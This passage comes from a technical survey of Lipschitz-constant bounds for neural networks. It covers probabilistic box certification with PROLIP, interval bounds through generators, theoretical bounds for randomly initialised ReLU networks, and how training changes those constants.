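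PROLIP is sound for a single box. Mangal and colleagues also sketch a search that adds up the results from many boxes, but it counts only pairs that fall in the same box. For example, ten disjoint boxes with probability 0.1 each cover the whole distribution but contain only a tenth of all pairs. The total for disjoint boxes is at most the probability of the most probable box. The search stops when its total reaches 1 − ε, so a single box must contain at least that share of the distribution, and all its images must lie within distance r of one another. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that this stopping condition is too strict.

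A direct calculation avoids part of this problem. Suppose a box contains a random input with probability 1 − δ and has a regional constant of at most k, and two random inputs are within distance r of each other with probability at least q. A pair can violate the Lipschitz inequality with constant k only if at least one input is outside the box, so the probability of a violation among close pairs is at most (1 − (1 − δ)²)/q. With δ = 0.01 and q = 0.2, the inequality holds for at least 90% of close pairs. This calculation does not require all the images in the box to be close together.

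Such a box was hard to find in the experiments. The generators took 100 random numbers as input, and the boxes extended 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 in each direction from five random centres.

| Classifier | Half-width 0.00001 | Half-width 0.001 | Half-width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.7 to 17.5 | 115 | 115 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 181,000 to 325,000 | 422,000 | 422,000 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 5.3 to 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ |

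At a half-width of 0.001, the computed image box already covered every possible image, so the bounds had reached their global values. A box of half-width 0.1 contains at most about 10⁻¹¹⁰ of the 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution. A box centred at zero needs a half-width of about 2.7 to contain half of it. Interval propagation through the generator therefore loses all local information at half-widths far too small for the box to contain a useful share of the inputs.

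When one input is fixed at x0, only the other is random. The inequality with L(x0, B_R) holds whenever the random input falls in the ball, so it holds with at least the probability of the ball, which does not need to be squared.

### Lipschitz constants at random initialisation

Training usually starts from random weights, and a network at this stage is simple enough to analyse mathematically. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) study ReLU networks with d inputs, one output, and h hidden layers of n neurons. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and with variance 2/n in the hidden layers and 1 in the output layer. The variance of 2/n preserves the average squared length of a vector passing through the hidden layers.

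At a fixed input, the average squared norm of the gradient is d if the biases are distributed symmetrically around zero. Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias switches it between on and off, so each neuron is on half the time. This halves the average squared size of the Jacobian, but the weight variance of 2/n doubles it, so each hidden layer leaves the average unchanged. The calculation ignores the rare case in which a pre-activation is exactly zero.

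Geuchen and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer, the global constant, which is the largest gradient norm over all inputs, lies with high probability between √d/(4√2) and a fixed multiple of √d, whatever the width and the distribution of the biases. When n and d are large, the gradient norm at a fixed input is also close to √d. The base-point and regional constants lie between these two values, so they are also of order √d. At random initialisation, the two kinds of local constant therefore differ by at most a constant factor.

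The norm-product bound, by contrast, grows with width. With 100 inputs, it is about 156 for 10,000 hidden neurons and about 1,430 for a million, while √d stays at 10. The output layer's norm grows as √n, but its weights are random and rarely line up with the direction the hidden layer stretches most.

For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues prove that the global constant is at least √d/4 with high probability if the biases are symmetric and n is at least a constant times dh². Their upper bound, for n > d + 2, is a constant times

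(3√2)^h · √(ln(en/(d + 1))) · √d.

At a fixed depth, the two bounds differ by a factor that grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the width. But the factor (3√2)^h grows exponentially with the depth h and reaches 1.9 million at ten layers. An earlier result avoids this exponential factor and shows that the constant is of order √d, up to logarithms. It requires all biases to be zero and the width to exceed roughly d⁴h, which is 100 million times the depth for 100 inputs.

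Another earlier result, also for zero biases, is that the norm of the gradient at a fixed input is at least of order √d · 2^(−h/2) with high probability. This lower bound shrinks with depth although the average squared norm does not, because a deep network's gradient can be small in most random draws and large in a few.

These results use the usual scaling in theoretical work. In the He initialisation common in practice, the weight variance depends on the number of inputs to each layer, and Geuchen and colleagues say that all the bounds must then be divided by √d. This makes the constant for one hidden layer of order 1. The results all use the 2-norm, but *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to every p-norm from 1 to infinity.

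The proof for one hidden layer also gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L of any trained network of that depth. Some neurons are on far out in one direction, and the others are on far out in the opposite direction. The network's slopes in these two regions add up to its slope with every ReLU removed, so at least one of them is at least half that large, which gives L ≥ ½‖W_2W_1‖. This bound equals the true constant for relu(x) − relu(−x). The inequality can fail with two hidden layers.

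### After training

*Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, removes the logarithmic growth with width for smooth activations. Its upper bounds hold for networks of finite width, both at random initialisation and throughout lazy training, where the weights of a very wide network move so little that the network behaves almost like a linear function of them. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* appears to discuss the same work, which it describes as assuming Gaussian weights, and it leaves a corresponding result for trained ReLU networks to future research.

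Practical networks often change their weights much more than this during training. Khromov and Singh trained five fully connected ReLU networks of different depths on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional version of the digit task. Beyond two layers, both the norm-product bound and the largest sampled Jacobian norm increased with depth after training, approximately as a power law. At initialisation, the sampled norms did not follow this trend with either depth or width. The sampled norms are lower bounds, so they do not determine exactly how the true constants grew. They are still strong evidence that training changes how the constant depends on depth, so formulas for random weights should not be used to predict the constant of a trained network.
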